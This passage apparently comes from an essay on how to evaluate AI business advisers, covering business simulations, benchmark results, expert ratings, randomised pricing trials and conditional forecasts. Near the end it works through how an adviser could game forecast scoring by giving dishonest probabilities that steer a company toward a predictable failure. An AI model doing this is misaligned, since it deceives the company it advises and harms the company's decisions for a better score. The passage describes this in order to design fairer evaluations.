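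Csaszar and colleagues describe a further objection from strategy scholars, who argue that the best strategies depend on new theories about how a market could work, and that a model can't find these theories in past data. The Kickstarter result weakens the broader claim that models can't judge new products. But it doesn't test whether a model can invent a strategy, because the founders had already designed the products and campaigns.

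### Simulated companies

Simulations can test decisions instead of predictions. Allen and McDonald (2026) used Back Bay Battery, a business school exercise in which players divide money between a company's current products and newer technology. They compared 34 language models with past results from 249 MBA students. Models improved until early 2025, but those from later that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than both earlier models and the students. They tended to put too much into the existing business and too little into future growth.

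That could be a real weakness in newer models or a result of how this exercise rewards investment. Csaszar and colleagues point out that simulations test performance against known payoffs, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance how its market will reward a new product.

Other simulations let AI agents run a business through hundreds of small decisions. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models started an online shop with the same amount of money, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished the year with 1,264 times as much as the worst. The same actions always lead to the same result in this simulation, so luck in the market can't explain the gap. But a model doesn't always choose the same actions. Qwen3.7-Max ended its five runs with between $6,290 and $358,790, so a single run could have been misleading about how well it usually does.

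Simulations can also show how much room for improvement remains. In *RetailBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached a net worth of 24,351 in its best run, while the researchers' near-ideal reference policy reached 131,510. Real companies have no such reference policy. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) runs a simulated lender through 11 years of booms and recessions, which would be far too long to wait for real outcomes.

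Most of these worlds don't respond to the model as competitors would. *CoffeeBench* (2026) goes further by having six AI agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain. Each tested model runs one roaster for 90 simulated days while a fixed model runs the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. This measures how well a model trades with copies of one AI system, which may differ from how well it would negotiate with people. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that simpler markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult.

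### Ratings of strategies and plans

Ratings are the easiest substitute for outcomes to collect, since a tester can get them as soon as the advice or plan exists. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage wrote business plans that scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for students who didn't use it. Only 52 students took part, 16 of them in the control group, and the p-value was 0.047. The difference in scores was 0.62 standard deviations, about 12 times the average effect on Kenyan businesses. The two studies tested different tools on different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it is easier to improve a plan's score than a business's income, because a plan can score well without anyone carrying it out or any customers liking it.

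Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found a correlation of about 0.52 between a language model's ratings of startup pitches and those of venture capitalists. As the later Kickstarter paper notes, such agreement doesn't show that either side is right. The Kickstarter results also give reason to doubt experts' ratings as an answer key for testing models, because the three investors agreed only modestly with one another and the worst investor's ranking was close to random.

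Researchers could check expert ratings against a randomised trial. Experts would rate several versions of an AI adviser from their answers alone, and researchers would randomly assign one version to each business owner. If owners with higher-rated versions also earned more, that would be some reason to trust ratings of similar advice. The trial would need thousands of businesses, but later testers could then use the ratings without repeating it.

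### Many small decisions

Strategic advice may be easier to check than the merger example suggests. Most companies carry out a strategy through many smaller choices, such as what to stock, what to charge and where to advertise. A company can randomise these choices and see results within weeks. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) took a similar approach on an online retail platform, measuring the effect of generative AI on sales. Unlike the Kenyan trial, it found little statistical evidence that the effect differed between larger and smaller sellers.

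A retailer with 3,140 products could let an AI system set the prices of a random half. If the standard deviation of profit per product is as large as the mean, that is enough products to detect a 10% effect in a single round. The result will be biased, though, if the products compete with one another. If the AI system cuts the price of one brand of coffee, a competing brand in the control group loses customers, and sales that only moved between brands are counted as part of the system's effect. Randomising whole shops avoids most of this bias but leaves far fewer units to compare.

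An AI system that kept winning such trials would deserve more trust on larger questions than one that kept losing. How much more depends on whether the skill transfers, which none of these studies has tested. Setting prices well requires knowledge of customers, while a merger's success also depends on factors such as whether two groups of managers can work together. The retailer can also correct a bad price the next week, so its trials don't show whether the system is careful enough with irreversible decisions.

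### Forecasts that begin with "if"

An adviser can also turn a recommendation into conditional forecasts of what will happen if the company takes each option. Suppose a company plans to open a branch in either Nakuru or Kisumu and asks an AI system how likely each branch would be to make a profit within a year. The forecasts have clear resolution criteria, and the difference between them shows how strongly the system favours one town. A company that makes hundreds of such choices could build a long record of the system's accuracy.

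However, as with the two health funding forecasts discussed earlier, only the forecast for the chosen option gets a score. This can reward bad advice. Suppose a branch in Nakuru has a 50% chance of making a profit, and one in Kisumu has a 10% chance. An honest adviser gives those figures, the company opens in Nakuru, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A dishonest adviser says 5% for Nakuru and 10% for Kisumu. The company opens in Kisumu, where the forecast is correct, and the adviser's expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The dishonest adviser scores better by steering the company towards a failure that is easy to predict. Training an AI system on such scores would reward it for doing the same.

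The company can fix this by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose it opens in the recommended town nine times out of ten and in the other town one time in ten, and divides each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. When it opens in the other town, the score for that town's forecast is therefore multiplied by ten. On average, the adviser's total equals the sum of the expected scores for both towns. The honest adviser's total is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 and the dishonest one's is about 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, so the honest adviser now has the better, lower score.

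Choosing at random also solves the problem in the earlier mask example, where a government's decision to require masks was a sign that the epidemic was getting worse. If a lottery picks the town, the choice doesn't depend on local conditions, so the results in the two towns can be compared fairly.

The drawback is that the company goes against its best information one time in ten. That may be acceptable for shop displays or even small branches, but no board would let a lottery decide on a merger. The board could still ask the adviser to forecast what would follow a merger, such as whether most senior engineers would stay for a year or whether costs would fall by a stated amount. Checking those forecasts would show how well the adviser understood the merged company, but not whether the two companies would have done better apart.
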